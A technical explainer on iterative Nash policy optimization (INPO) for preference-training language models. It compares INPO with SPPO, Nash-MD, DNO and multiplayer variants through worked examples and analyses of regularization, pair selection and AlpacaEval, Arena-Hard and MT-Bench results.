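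If τ is too small, a trick that the oracle favors can become common even if it is very rare under the reference policy. Suppose one response in a million from the reference policy contains such a trick, and the oracle prefers responses with the trick to ordinary ones 90% of the time. Against any mixture of the two, a response with the trick has a win rate 0.4 higher than an ordinary one, so at equilibrium the trick's log-odds rise by 0.4/τ from their initial −13.8 nats. With τ = 0.1, they rise by 4, and about one response in 18,000 contains the trick. With τ below 0.029, they rise by more than 13.8, and most responses contain it.

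At τ = 0.00167 they rise by 240 nats, so the penalty would stop only tricks rarer than about 1 in 10^104. One exact round at η = 0.005 would add 80 nats, and τ has no effect in that round. In a three-round run, rare tricks are probably held back more by how seldom the model samples them, since it cannot learn from wins it never sees.

The case for τ is stronger for habits that build up gradually, such as longer answers. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for nine rounds with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), another mirror-descent method for the unregularized game. Their oracle was a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. The trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval peaked at 29.2% in the third round and then declined, which they attribute to over-optimization of the oracle. Adding a KL penalty of the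 kind INPO uses gave 34.2% after three rounds, and combining it with a second penalty, the KL divergence in the opposite direction, gave 35.4%. The gain was 4.9 points on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but only 1.3 points on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

These gains are larger than those in the INPO ablation, but over-optimization may not explain all of them. The version with INPO's kind of penalty was already more than five points ahead after two rounds, before SPPO began to decline. Tang and colleagues also tuned the type and weight of the penalty for each starting model but ran SPPO with its default settings. The penalty also made the output more varied. Diversity, measured by the overlap between 16 answers to the same prompt, fell slightly over three rounds of SPPO and rose with the KL penalty.

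A KL penalty is not a reliable safeguard, even at a sensible weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* and the older reinforcement-learning methods both include one, yet *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that they still over-optimize when they learn from a fixed data set, and therefore need more data than necessary. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. Making a response a million times as likely adds 13.8τ to the penalty each time the model uses it. At INPO's setting this is 0.023, about enough to cancel a two-point gain in win rate. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio rather than its logarithm, so it penalizes such a change far more heavily. When Tang and colleagues tried it, however, the win rate after three rounds was 30.0%, better than SPPO's but well below the result with the KL penalty.

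The experiments with COMAL and ONPO don't show whether the fixed penalty for moving away from the reference policy does more good than harm. Liu and colleagues kept the comparison controlled in their Qwen2 runs by using the training oracle as the judge, so a model that exploited the oracle would have looked better than it was. ONPO, which has no such penalty, beat INPO by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, where the judge is independent, but it also changed the update. Separating the two effects would take long runs of INPO with and without the penalty, with η tuned separately for each, scored by people or by a model that had no part in the training.

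## How INPO differs from SPPO and other self-play methods

The method most similar to INPO is Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced two months before INPO appeared. Both methods train a language model by mirror descent on judgments of its own responses. Without INPO's pull toward the reference policy, they would aim for exactly the same policy in each round. They also use different losses to train the model toward that policy. SPPO's loss sets a target for each response, which requires an estimate of the response's win rate, whereas INPO's sets a target for the difference between two responses and requires only a verdict on which is better.

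### Fitting one response at a time

In INPO's notation, SPPO's exact update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/η)

(Wu and colleagues write η for the step size, which is 1/η here.) This is Freund and Schapire's multiplicative weights rule, or INPO's update with τ = 0. Taking logarithms gives

log[π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)] = P(y ≻ π_t)/η − log Z_t

where Z_t again makes the probabilities sum to 1. INPO subtracts the same equation for a second response, which removes log Z_t. Wu and colleagues fit the equation as it stands, so they need values for both terms on the right. They estimate the win rate by drawing K responses to the prompt and averaging the oracle's probabilities for y against all K of them. They replace log Z_t with the constant 1/(2η). The loss is then

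average over y drawn from π_t of [log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − (P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)/η]²

where P̂ is the estimated win rate. A response that wins more than half its comparisons should become more likely, and one that wins less than half should become less likely.

In their experiments, Wu and colleagues drew five responses per prompt, compared them with PairRM, a small preference model, and trained on the best and worst. They set the step size 1/η to 1,000, five times the value in the INPO experiments.

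| | SPPO | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| What the loss fits | Log-ratio of one response | Difference between the log-ratios of two responses |
| Win rate | Estimated from K samples | Averaged by the regression |
| Normalizing constant | Replaced by 1/(2η) | Cancels |
| Oracle queries | Every pair among K responses | One per training pair |
| Tie to the reference policy | None | Weight τ/η |

### The normalizing constant

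SPPO's constant, 1/(2η), equals log Z_t if every response wins half its comparisons against the current policy, and is too small otherwise. Because the average win rate is 1/2 and the exponential function is convex, log Z_t is at least 1/(2η). It is at most 1/η because no win rate exceeds 1. Wu and colleagues give the same range. When the steps are small, the error is roughly the variance of the win rates divided by 2η², so doubling the step size, 1/η, roughly quadruples the error.

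The table applies this to the first round of the three-response game, using exact win rates. The last two columns give the probability of C, which starts at 0.2, and C wins 49% of the time.

| Step size 1/η | True log Z_t | SPPO's constant | C after the exact step | C at the minimum of SPPO's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.012 | 1 | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| 200 | 113.3 | 100 | 4.5 × 10^(−8) | 0.016 |
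| 1,000 | 569.3 | 500 | 7 × 10^(−36) | 9 × 10^(−6) |

At a step size of 2, the approximation makes almost no difference. At 200, SPPO's loss sets a target of a 14-nat rise in A's log-probability. A already has half the probability, so its log-probability can rise by at most 0.69 nats, and the target is 13.3 nats too high. The targets for B and C are too high by the same amount. As a result, C's log-probability falls by about 2.5 nats, whereas the exact step would lower it by 15.3. In this game the error makes the update smaller, which may be useful because the exact step is far too large.

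A language model can meet such targets more easily because a typical long response has a tiny probability. Such a response can gain 14 nats of log-probability, with the extra probability coming from responses that never appeared in the sample. If the model meets every target, the odds between any two sampled responses are still correct, because the error is the same for both. But the wrong constant changes how much probability the sampled responses take from all the others.

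INPO has no such error, but its loss does not constrain whether the two responses in a pair become more or less likely together. Wu and colleagues make this objection to pairwise losses such as DPO's and IPO's, which can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's likelihood drops even more.

A special case shows exactly what SPPO adds. Suppose K = 2 and the oracle is certain about the winner. Wu and colleagues count a response as one of its own opponents, with a win probability of 1/2, so the estimated win rates are 3/4 for the winner and 1/4 for the loser. The targets are then 1/(4η) and −1/(4η). Writing r(y) for log[π(y)/π_t(y)], the SPPO loss on the pair is

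[r(y_w) − 1/(4η)]² + [r(y_l) + 1/(4η)]² = ½ [r(y_w) − r(y_l) − 1/(2η)]² + ½ [r(y_w) + r(y_l)]²

The first term on the right is half of INPO's loss with τ = 0, including the same constant target. The second term penalizes any change that moves the log-probabilities of both responses in the same direction. At η = 0.5, for example, INPO's target for the difference is 1. A model that lowered the winner's log-probability by 1 nat and the loser's by 2 would have zero loss under INPO but a loss of 4.5 under SPPO.

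This matters most when data are scarce. In the earlier sample that contained only comparisons of A with B, INPO's loss was the same for the policies (0.6, 0.198, 0.202) and (0.3, 0.099, 0.601). SPPO's loss penalizes the second policy because that policy makes the usual winner less likely. With unlimited data, INPO does not have this problem, because comparisons among all the responses determine the whole policy.

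### What it costs to estimate a win rate

Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average of independent outcomes is likely to be from its true value. With n yes-or-no comparisons, the chance that an estimated win rate is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). By this bound, keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 comparisons per response. The ONPO paper (Zhang et al.) puts the requirement at more than 100. With exactly 100, the inequality guarantees this accuracy with only 73% confidence.

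Even 185 comparisons are far too few at the step sizes these methods use. With η = 0.005, an error of 0.1 moves the target by 20 nats. Limiting that shift to 1 nat would take about 74,000 comparisons per response, or 1.8 million at SPPO's step size of 1,000.

In practice, SPPO uses much rougher estimates. It compares every pair among K responses, which takes K(K − 1)/2 queries, or 10 per prompt at its chosen setting of K = 5. INPO chooses its training pairs through a knockout tournament among eight responses, which takes 11 queries, whereas comparing every pair would take 28. Zhang and colleagues stress that the number of queries grows with the square of K for SPPO and in proportion to K for INPO, but at the settings each group chose for its own method, the two use nearly the same number.

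The extra comparisons may also matter less than the theory suggests. Wu and colleagues estimated the two win rates from a single comparison between the best and worst responses, as in the K = 2 case above, while still choosing the pair from five. K = 5 did better on AlpacaEval after the first round, but the difference shrank in later rounds. They conclude that SPPO is robust to noise in the estimates. This weakens the suggestion by Zhang and colleagues that estimation errors limit SPPO's performance, although changing K also changes the step size. Because each response counts as its own opponent, the estimates move toward 1/2, with their distance from it multiplied by 1 − 1/K on average. For randomly drawn pairs, K = 2 gives half the intended step and K = 5 gives four-fifths of it.

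### Does INPO avoid estimating win rates?

INPO never computes a win rate, but its regression still has to estimate one implicitly by averaging over opponents, so the estimation error appears as noise in the labels. For example, in the first round at η = 0.005, response A's exact target is (0.57 − 0.5)/0.005, or 14 nats. If SPPO used yes-or-no verdicts against four random opponents, A's label would have a standard deviation of about 40 nats. A single INPO label is either +100 or −100 nats.

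Averaging four INPO labels for A would reduce the standard deviation to about 50 nats. SPPO's is lower, at 40, only because its average includes A's comparison with itself, a certain tie that shrinks both the noise and the target by a fifth. Each verdict is therefore equally informative in both methods. SPPO averages the verdicts before training, while in INPO the network averages them as it trains.

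If the network generalizes well, similar prompts and responses may give it a better estimate than five responses to one prompt. The trainer can also spread a fixed number of queries over more prompts.

SPPO also gains accuracy because PairRM returns probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. A verdict depends on chance twice, in which opponent is sampled and in which response wins, while an exact probability depends only on the opponent. In the three-response game, one exact probability is as informative about a response's win rate as about 10 verdicts for A, 6 for B and 15 for C. Replacing verdicts with exact probabilities in the example above would reduce the noise in SPPO's label from 40 nats to 12.

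This benefit comes from the oracle and does not require SPPO's loss. INPO could also use the probabilities by weighting the two possible orderings of each pair, as Calandriello and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues had a preference model that could supply these probabilities, but they trained only on which response it ranked higher.

The gain is also smaller if the probabilities are unreliable. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports that when two responses mean the same thing, the judge in SPPO often picks an arbitrary winner with high confidence. If PairRM gave a response a 90% chance of beating a paraphrase of itself, that one comparison would raise the response's estimated win rate by 0.08 when K = 5. At a step size of 1,000, this would move the target by 80 nats. *S-SPPO* corrects for this by measuring how similar the two responses are in meaning and moving the preference toward a tie when they match.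 INPO's labels are no better, because a pair of paraphrases gets the same target of 100 nats as any other pair. The errors cancel if the arbitrary choice goes each way equally often, but they accumulate if the judge consistently favours one style of wording.

### How much the reference policy explains

Unlike SPPO, INPO penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, but this penalty seems to explain little of INPO's advantage. Zhang and colleagues trained INPO without the penalty, using the same preference model as SPPO, and it scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.6 with the penalty and 32.8 for SPPO. So 8.8 of the 9.8 points come from other differences, such as the loss, the step size or the choice of training pairs. The experiment did not vary these one at a time, so it cannot show which of them matters.

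### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash-MD together with the game itself. Its update starts from a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies:

π'_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−τ/η) · π_ref(y)^(τ/η)

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_t(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π'_t)/η)

INPO's update has the same first factor and differs only in using the win rate against π_t instead of π'_t. In the three-response game with η = 0.5 and τ = 1/6, the two methods take the same first step. After the second step, Nash-MD reaches (0.606, 0.199, 0.195) and INPO reaches (0.604, 0.197, 0.199). C gains slightly less under Nash-MD because C beats A, and the mixture puts less probability on A than π_t does.

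Because Nash-MD uses the mixture, its exponent contains only a win rate, which lies between 0 and 1, so the proof that its last policy converges needs no assumption about log-ratios. For a language model, though, Nash-MD has to approximate the mixture, as IPO-MD does, and Zhang and colleagues point out in the ONPO paper that the guarantees of this approximation are unclear. The practical version also uses reinforcement learning, sampling one response from the current policy and the other from the approximate mixture, with the preference model's probability as the reward. A second variant, Nash-EMA, replaces the mixture with a model whose weights are a moving average of past weights.

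### Online IPO

The online version of IPO from Calandriello and colleagues minimizes the IPO loss on new pairs that the model draws at every gradient step. The gradient acts on the log-ratios but not on the sampling, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing which pairs it draws. INPO instead works in a few large rounds, so in each round a developer can generate all the responses, query the oracle and train the model as separate jobs. Zhang and colleagues also argue that online IPO needs policy-gradient methods, which they describe as compute-intensive and unstable. Constant sampling does take a lot of compute, but the instability is less certain, since each step is still the gradient of a squared loss on a pair. An advantage of drawing new pairs at every step is that the model never trains for long against an outdated version of itself.

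### Direct Nash Optimization

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) has the same exact update as SPPO but fits it with a logistic loss. For each pair, the method, DNO, computes both win rates against the current policy and trains the model so that

σ(η · [log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y')/π_t(y'))]) = σ(P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t))

When the two sides match, the difference in log-ratios is the difference in win rates divided by η, as in INPO with τ = 0. Computing the right-hand side again requires win rates, so the practical version, DNO-Prct, replaces it with 1 and keeps only pairs in which one response wins by a large margin. The result is DPO with the current policy as the reference, repeated every round. The approximation is poor even for extreme pairs, because two win rates can differ by at most 1, which limits the right-hand side to σ(1), or 0.73. For A and B in the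 first round of the three-response game, it is 0.545. As in ordinary DPO, training toward 1 also removes the finite target that would have limited the step. DNO-Prct retains the game only in that each round uses responses from the latest model.

### Several opponents

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the game to n players, arguing that a single opponent captures too little of the variety in human preferences. In their exact update, each player starts from the geometric mean of the other players' policies and favours responses with a high average win rate against them. If all players share an oracle and start from the same policy, they make the same update and stay identical. The geometric mean is then the current policy, and the update is the same as SPPO's. The convergence guarantee covers players with a shared oracle, so it gives no reason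 to expect more from n identical players than from two.

The practical version differs more from SPPO. It draws both responses from the current policy and uses a pairwise loss like INPO's, but its log-ratio can include several past policies, each with its own weight. These policies serve only as anchors and don't generate responses for the current model to beat. INPO fits this form as a three-player method, with weight 1 − τ/η on the current policy and τ/η on the reference policy. (One overview in the paper swaps these weights.) In a three-round run, the three-player version uses the same two anchors as INPO for the first two rounds. In the third, the second round's starting policy replaces the reference policy.

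With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, AlpacaEval scores rose from 53.3 with one player to 54.3 with two, 57.3 with three and 57.4 with four. INPO scored 56.1. Wu, Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with INPO over three runs and with different judges. Their method's advantage over INPO was 1.0 point with GPT-5-mini, 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with an older GPT-4 model, so its size depends heavily on the judge. They tuned their own method by searching over six values for each of two history weights, but ran INPO with the settings from its paper. Because the two losses are so similar, this tuning may explain part of the gain.

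Another version gives each player its own reward model, to represent judges who disagree. The best of the three models scored 59.6 on AlpacaEval, and using three players instead of two added 1.8 to 3.9 points. This version addresses a limit of INPO, which averages all disagreement into one oracle before training. But when the players have different reward models, one player's gain is no longer another's loss, and the proof of convergence to a Nash equilibrium no longer applies.

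## From the algorithm to a training run

INPO's derivation assumes that both responses in a training pair are drawn at random from the current policy. Zhang and colleagues instead trained on the best and worst of eight draws, so the proof that verdicts can replace win rates does not cover their data. Most of their other settings come from *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a recipe for training a model with DPO in rounds.

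### One round, step by step

The starting model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Dong and colleagues fine-tuned for one pass over public instruction data. It is the reference policy throughout and the current policy in round one. The same group supplied both oracles, a Bradley–Terry reward model and a preference model, which are used instead of human judges during training.

Each round begins with about 20,000 new prompts, and the current model writes eight responses to each. The oracle picks out a best response, y_w, and a worst, y_l. The trainer then needs the log-probabilities of both under the reference policy and the current policy. Neither policy changes during the round, and τ is a third of η, so the four numbers combine into one constant per pair:

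c = (1/3) · log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] + (2/3) · log[π_t(y_w)/π_t(y_l)]

Training adjusts the new policy π to minimize the average of

(log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − c − 100)²

where 100 is 1/(2η). A trainer who computes c in advance has to keep only one model in memory during training. The developer smiles724, in *MNPO Training Pipeline*, does something similar in the public code for Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization, where a separate step stores log-probabilities under the earlier models before each round of training. After the third round, the latest policy is the finished model.

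| Setting | Value in the main INPO experiments |
|---|---|
| Rounds | 3 |
| Prompts per round | about 20,000, all new |
| Responses per prompt | 8 |
| Training pairs per prompt | at most 1 |
| η | 0.005, chosen by grid search |
| τ | η/3, or about 0.00167 |
| Peak learning rate | 5 × 10^(−7), with a cosine schedule and 3% warm-up |
| Batch size | 128 pairs |

At this batch size, one pass over a round's data takes at most 157 updates. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of passes. Dong and colleagues made two passes in their DPO runs, at the same peak learning rate. That rate is a fortieth of the one they used for supervised fine-tuning. In an early version of their COMAL experiments, Liu and colleagues ran INPO with three passes over 10,000 prompts in batches of 32, or about 940 updates per round.

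Training takes a moderate amount of computing power. Liu and colleagues report that, in their later experiments with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 18 rounds of 10,000 prompts with five responses per prompt took about 100 hours on eight A6000 graphics cards.

### Eleven comparisons

With the reward model, finding the best and worst response takes eight scores. The preference model can only compare two responses at a time, so Zhang and colleagues run a tournament:

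- They split the eight responses into four pairs and compare each pair, which takes 4 comparisons.
- The four winners play a knockout for the best response, which takes 3.
- The four losers play a knockout in which the loser advances, which takes another 3 and leaves the worst response.
- The best response then meets the worst, which takes 1.

For K responses, where K is a power of two, the tournament takes 3K/2 − 1 comparisons. Doubling K from 8 to 16 would raise the number from 11 to 23, while comparing every pair of 16 responses would take 120. Dong and colleagues had ranked responses with their reward model, partly because ranking them with a pairwise model is much more complicated. The tournament avoids this complication by finding only the best and worst responses.

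The eleventh comparison is a filter: the trainer keeps the pair only if the best response beats the worst. If the preference model's judgments followed a consistent ranking, the tournament would find the true best and worst of the eight responses, and this check would never fail. Apart from ties, which go to whichever response comes first, a failure therefore means that the judgments contain a cycle or change when the model compares the same pair again. The share of prompts that fail would be an easily computed measure of how often a real oracle is inconsistent, but the INPO paper does not report it.

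The filter also works against INPO's purpose, which is to handle preferences that no ranking can represent. It discards pairs where the oracle's preference contradicts the tournament's ranking.

### Why train on the extremes?

Dong and colleagues justify the choice as a form of exploration. In their theory, a learner gains most from comparing two policies that differ in ways it is still uncertain about, provided that both stay close to the current policy. Nobody can compute that uncertainty exactly for a large network, so they use the best-of-eight and worst-of-eight versions of the current policy as a substitute. Picking the best of n responses moves the distribution by at most log n − (n − 1)/n in KL divergence, which is 1.2 nats for n = 8. Their guarantee is for learning a Bradley–Terry reward, so it does not carry over to INPO's loss.

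A more practical benefit is a clearer label. If the responses' rewards follow a normal distribution, two random responses differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, and the best and worst of eight differ by 2.8. The wider gap makes the label less likely to be nearly random, which matters when each prompt supplies only one label.

Selection magnifies the oracle's biases by the same factor of about 2.5. Dong and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.06 between their reward model's scores and response length, and 0.19 for an older reward model. Under the same normal approximation, a correlation of 0.06 makes the winner longer than the loser by an average of 0.07 standard deviations in random pairs and 0.17 in best-and-worst pairs. Their trained model still wrote much longer responses than the starting model, and they tested a length penalty as a remedy.

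### How selection changes the step

With selected pairs, a response's average label no longer reflects its win rate.

Suppose the oracle ranks all responses consistently and always picks the higher-ranked one. A response at the 60th percentile then beats 60% of random draws. But it is about 17 times as likely to be the best of its group of eight as the worst, since (0.6/0.4)^7 ≈ 17, so it wins 94% of the best-and-worst pairs it appears in. The table shows how far an exact fit at η = 0.005 would shift the log-odds between responses at different percentiles in the first round.

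| Percentiles compared | Independent pairs | Best and worst of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 60th over 40th | 40 nats | about 89 nats |
| 90th over 60th | 60 nats | about 6 nats |
| 90th over 10th | 160 nats | about 100 nats |

The exact mirror descent step spreads responses in proportion to their win rates. Fitting the selected pairs comes close to sorting responses into two groups, good and bad, 100 nats apart. The fit therefore separates middling responses much more sharply than the exact step would, but it barely distinguishes a good response from a very good one. Later rounds may restore some of that distinction, when the improved model's samples come mainly from the better group and the oracle ranks them against each other.

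With a cyclic oracle, the step can also change direction. In the three-response game, suppose the tournament always follows the more likely verdict, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With eight draws from the reference policy, about 41% of tournaments produce a usable pair. In 44%, the response picked as worst beats the one picked as best, and in the remaining 15% the same response is picked as both. A beats B in 66% of the usable pairs, C beats A in 28%, and B beats C in 6%. The next table compares the fitted shifts in log-odds at η = 0.5.

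| Training data | A over B | C over B | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs, verdicts drawn with the oracle's probabilities | +0.36 | +0.20 | −0.16 |
| Independent pairs, the more likely verdict every time | +0.40 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| Best and worst of eight, the more likely verdict every time | +0.79 | +1.29 | +0.50 |

The derivation assumes the data in the top row, where C falls relative to A. In the middle row, the trainer rounds the oracle's probabilities to 0 or 1, and this alone makes C rise relative to A. Rounding also moves the unregularized Nash policy to the even mixture, which "always A" beats 56.7% of the time under the original probabilities. Selection then makes the shifts two to five times as large.

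Selecting pairs departs from the proof, but this need not harm the model. In this game the selected pairs lead to the policy (0.518, 0.141, 0.341). Its strongest rival, "always C", beats it 52.4% of the time, while the strongest rival to the exact step's policy wins 55.2% of the time. The better result here is luck, since nothing in the selection rule steers the policy toward the equilibrium.

Following the proof would have taken fewer queries. The tournament's first four comparisons are each between two independent draws, so they are the pairs the derivation requires if all eight responses come from the unaltered current policy. Training on them would give 80,000 valid pairs per round for 80,000 queries, instead of at most 20,000 selected pairs for 220,000. The labels would be noisier and each pass would take four times as long. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the two approaches, so it's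 unclear how much of INPO's performance depends on selection.

Even those four pairs might not qualify exactly. Dong and colleagues draw half of the responses at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens likelier. For example, if the model would choose between two tokens with probabilities of 70% and 30%, the first rises to 77%. Zhang and colleagues adopt this sampling strategy but don't list temperatures. If they also used 0.7 for half of the responses, that half came from a sharper policy than π_t.

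### Does training reach the 100-nat target?

The squared loss sets a target gap of 100 nats between each winner and loser, relative to the mix of the reference and current policies. The gap is summed over all tokens, so for two 500-token responses it would take an average rise of 0.1 nats per token in the winner and an equal fall in the loser, or a change of about 10% in each token's probability. The INPO paper does not report the gaps its models reached, so it is unclear whether a few hundred updates at a very low learning rate are enough to reach the target.

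What η does depends on how large the gaps get before training stops. The loss pushes a pair's current gap h upward with a strength of 2(100 − h), which is 200 at the start of the first round and still 180 when h reaches 10. If training stops around there, every pair has received nearly the same push throughout, and the loss has been almost linear in h. The learning rate and the number of updates would then limit the step, and η would act mainly as a scale on the gradient. Adam-type optimizers, the usual choice for language models, divide each gradient by its recent typical size, which would cancel most of that scale.

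The pull toward the reference policy would also nearly vanish. At the start of a later round, h equals a third of the pair's log-odds shift since training began. For a shift of 10 nats, that lowers the initial push from 200 to about 193, or roughly 3%. Removing the penalty would only undo this reduction, which seems too small to easily explain a real gain of one or two benchmark points in the ablation. Either the shifts were tens of nats, or much of that difference was noise between runs.

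This reasoning is inferred from the loss, but later experiments partly test it. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with INPO and with iterative IPO, which has no fixed reference policy, at η = 0.002, where the target is 250 nats, and at η = 0.1, where it is 5. At 0.002 both methods deteriorated rapidly after six rounds, and keeping them stable for longer required raising η to about 0.1. If η only scaled the gradient, the two settings should have behaved much alike under an Adam-type optimizer. The smaller target evidently restrained training, which suggests that ordinary runs reach gaps of at least several nats.

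The win rates between these models, as judged by the training oracle, are consistent with this. At η = 0.002, where the pull toward the reference policy should be weak relative to the target, iterative IPO's best model beat INPO's in 54% of comparisons, and the two methods tied on a Qwen2.5 model. The pull had a much larger effect at η = 0.1. After 18 rounds, iterative IPO matched its own best small-η model, while INPO lost to its small-η model in 87% of comparisons.

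But exact updates would also produce some of this pattern, because INPO discounts older rounds and iterative IPO does not. The training loss would be a more direct test. It starts at 10,000 in the first round, and a final value near 8,100 would mean typical gaps of about 10 nats.

### A constant η and prompts that never return

The last-iterate theorem requires steps that shrink over time, but Zhang and colleagues keep η at 3τ. Over three rounds, this is more cautious than the theorem's schedule, which with the same τ would set η to 1.5τ, 2τ and 2.5τ, giving targets of 200, 150 and 120 nats instead of 100. The bounds are uninformative at these settings with either choice, so the constant η is probably the least important departure from the theory.

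The change of prompts matters more. The derivation treats each prompt as a separate game and improves the policy for that prompt over successive rounds. The experiments use new prompts in every round, so each prompt gets only one round of comparisons. INPO's correction for cycles depends on fresh comparisons in later rounds, so here it can work only indirectly, if what the network learns from one prompt carries over to similar ones.

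Longer runs reuse prompts. Liu and colleagues split about 60,000 prompts into six sets and use one set per round, so a full pass takes six rounds and 18 rounds make three passes. By their count, the three rounds in the INPO paper equal one pass over a prompt collection of that size.

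## Benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues tested INPO on three widely used chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4 models, and it beat iterative DPO and SPPO on all three. Later experiments mostly confirm this ranking, though INPO's lead over SPPO is smaller. INPO also leads when its oracle is a reward model that cannot produce cyclic preferences, so INPO's ability to handle cycles cannot fully explain its success.

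### The benchmarks and their judges

AlpacaEval 2.0 contains 805 instructions from five older data sets, and GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer to each one with its own. In Arena-Hard v0.1, the same judge compares the model's answers to 500 technical problems with those of GPT-4-0314, a March 2023 version of GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, so GPT-4 rates 160 answers.

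The main argument for AlpacaEval is that its length-corrected scores rank models almost exactly as people do on Chatbot Arena, a crowdsourced site where they vote on models' answers. In the ONPO paper, Zhang and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 0.98.

Researchers still use all three benchmarks, but often in modified form. *InSPO* (2025) adds an Arena-Hard score that corrects for style, and shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders because judges can favour an answer for its position. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) uses GPT-4o as the judge on all three benchmarks and as the opponent on AlpacaEval, while *InSPO* names the much older text-davinci-003 as its AlpacaEval opponent. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even on the same benchmark. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) describes AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard as the more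 reliable benchmarks. MT-Bench hardly separates the methods in the INPO experiments, where every trained model scores between 8.2 and 8.5.

The INPO scores are from 2024, and the judges and opponents were models from 2023. Win rates against those opponents can help show which training method worked best from a given starting point, but a high win rate does not mean that a model is strong by current standards.

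### The 2024 scores

Each method in the table started from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Iterative DPO repeats DPO in rounds, each with new preference pairs from the latest model.

| Method | Oracle | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
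| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

With the preference model, INPO beats the next-best method by 9.8 points on AlpacaEval and 8.2 on Arena-Hard. Each of these scores has a standard error of roughly 2 points from the limited number of questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the leads. The MT-Bench lead of 0.14 is much weaker evidence, because it would disappear if the judge had rated 22 of INPO's 160 answers one point lower.

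Zhang and colleagues also list scores for much larger models. On AlpacaEval, the INPO model outscores Claude 3 Opus (40.5) and GPT-4-0613 (30.2) and trails only GPT-4 Turbo (55.0). On Arena-Hard, it matches GPT-4-0613 (37.9) and trails Claude 3 Opus (60.4) by more than 20 points. Preference training teaches a model to write answers that an AI judge favours, which can raise its AlpacaEval score faster than its ability to solve hard problems. AlpacaEval may therefore overrate such a model, even though its scores across models generally agree with human votes.

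### A lead without cycles

With the Bradley–Terry reward model as oracle, whose preferences cannot form cycles, INPO beats iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval and 10.5 on Arena-Hard. With the preference model, whose preferences can be cyclic, INPO's lead is larger on AlpacaEval (14.1 points) but smaller on Arena-Hard (8.2). If INPO's main advantage were its handling of cycles, we would expect a larger lead on both benchmarks.

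Zhang and colleagues note that models trained with the preference model generally score higher, and take this as evidence for dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption. A simpler explanation is that the preference model is a more accurate judge, as it was on the reasoning questions in RewardBench. Iterative DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, yet it gained 5.4 points on Arena-Hard from using the preference model, compared with 3.1 for INPO. On AlpacaEval, however, INPO gained 5.0 points and iterative DPO only 0.2. The training procedure also gave INPO little chance to correct for cyclic preferences, since each prompt appeared in only one round and the tournament discarded pairs that contradicted its ranking.

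The runs without a penalty showed that the pull toward the reference policy explains little of INPO's lead. Differences in tuning may explain more. Zhang and colleagues tried five values of η for INPO, but they ran iterative DPO and SPPO from published recipes and code and don't mention tuning either one. They don't explain how they picked η. If they used the benchmark scores, INPO's result is the best of five attempts, while each baseline had one.

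Tuning can change scores by as much as the choice of method. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports that plain DPO's AlpacaEval score fell from 19.2 to 10.4 when the weight on its KL penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.05. This 8.8-point drop exceeds most of the gaps between methods in the INPO table. It shows why a comparison needs equal tuning, but because it came from a different training setup, it is not evidence that Zhang and colleagues tuned their baselines badly.

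### A stronger starting model

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained on human preferences.

| Benchmark | Before training | Iterative DPO | SPPO | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.8 | 35.4 | 39.2 | 41.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 21.2 | 37.1 | 37.9 | 42.5 |
| MT-Bench | 7.97 | 8.35 | 8.42 | 8.43 |

INPO adds 17.0 points on AlpacaEval when it starts from the Instruct model, compared with 26.6 from the weaker starting model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Meta's earlier preference training left less to gain. INPO's lead over SPPO also falls, from 9.8 points to 2.6, because SPPO scores 6.4 points higher from the Instruct model while INPO's final score barely changes. Iterative DPO also scores 6.9 points higher from the Instruct model. On AlpacaEval, the choice of method therefore matters more when the starting model has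 had no preference training.

### Academic benchmarks

Preference training can damage abilities that a model learned earlier, so Zhang and colleagues also ran six tests scored by fixed answers or rules. The tests cover following explicit instructions (IFEval), graduate-level science (GPQA), broad knowledge (MMLU), common sense (HellaSwag), avoiding popular falsehoods (TruthfulQA) and math word problems (GSM8K).

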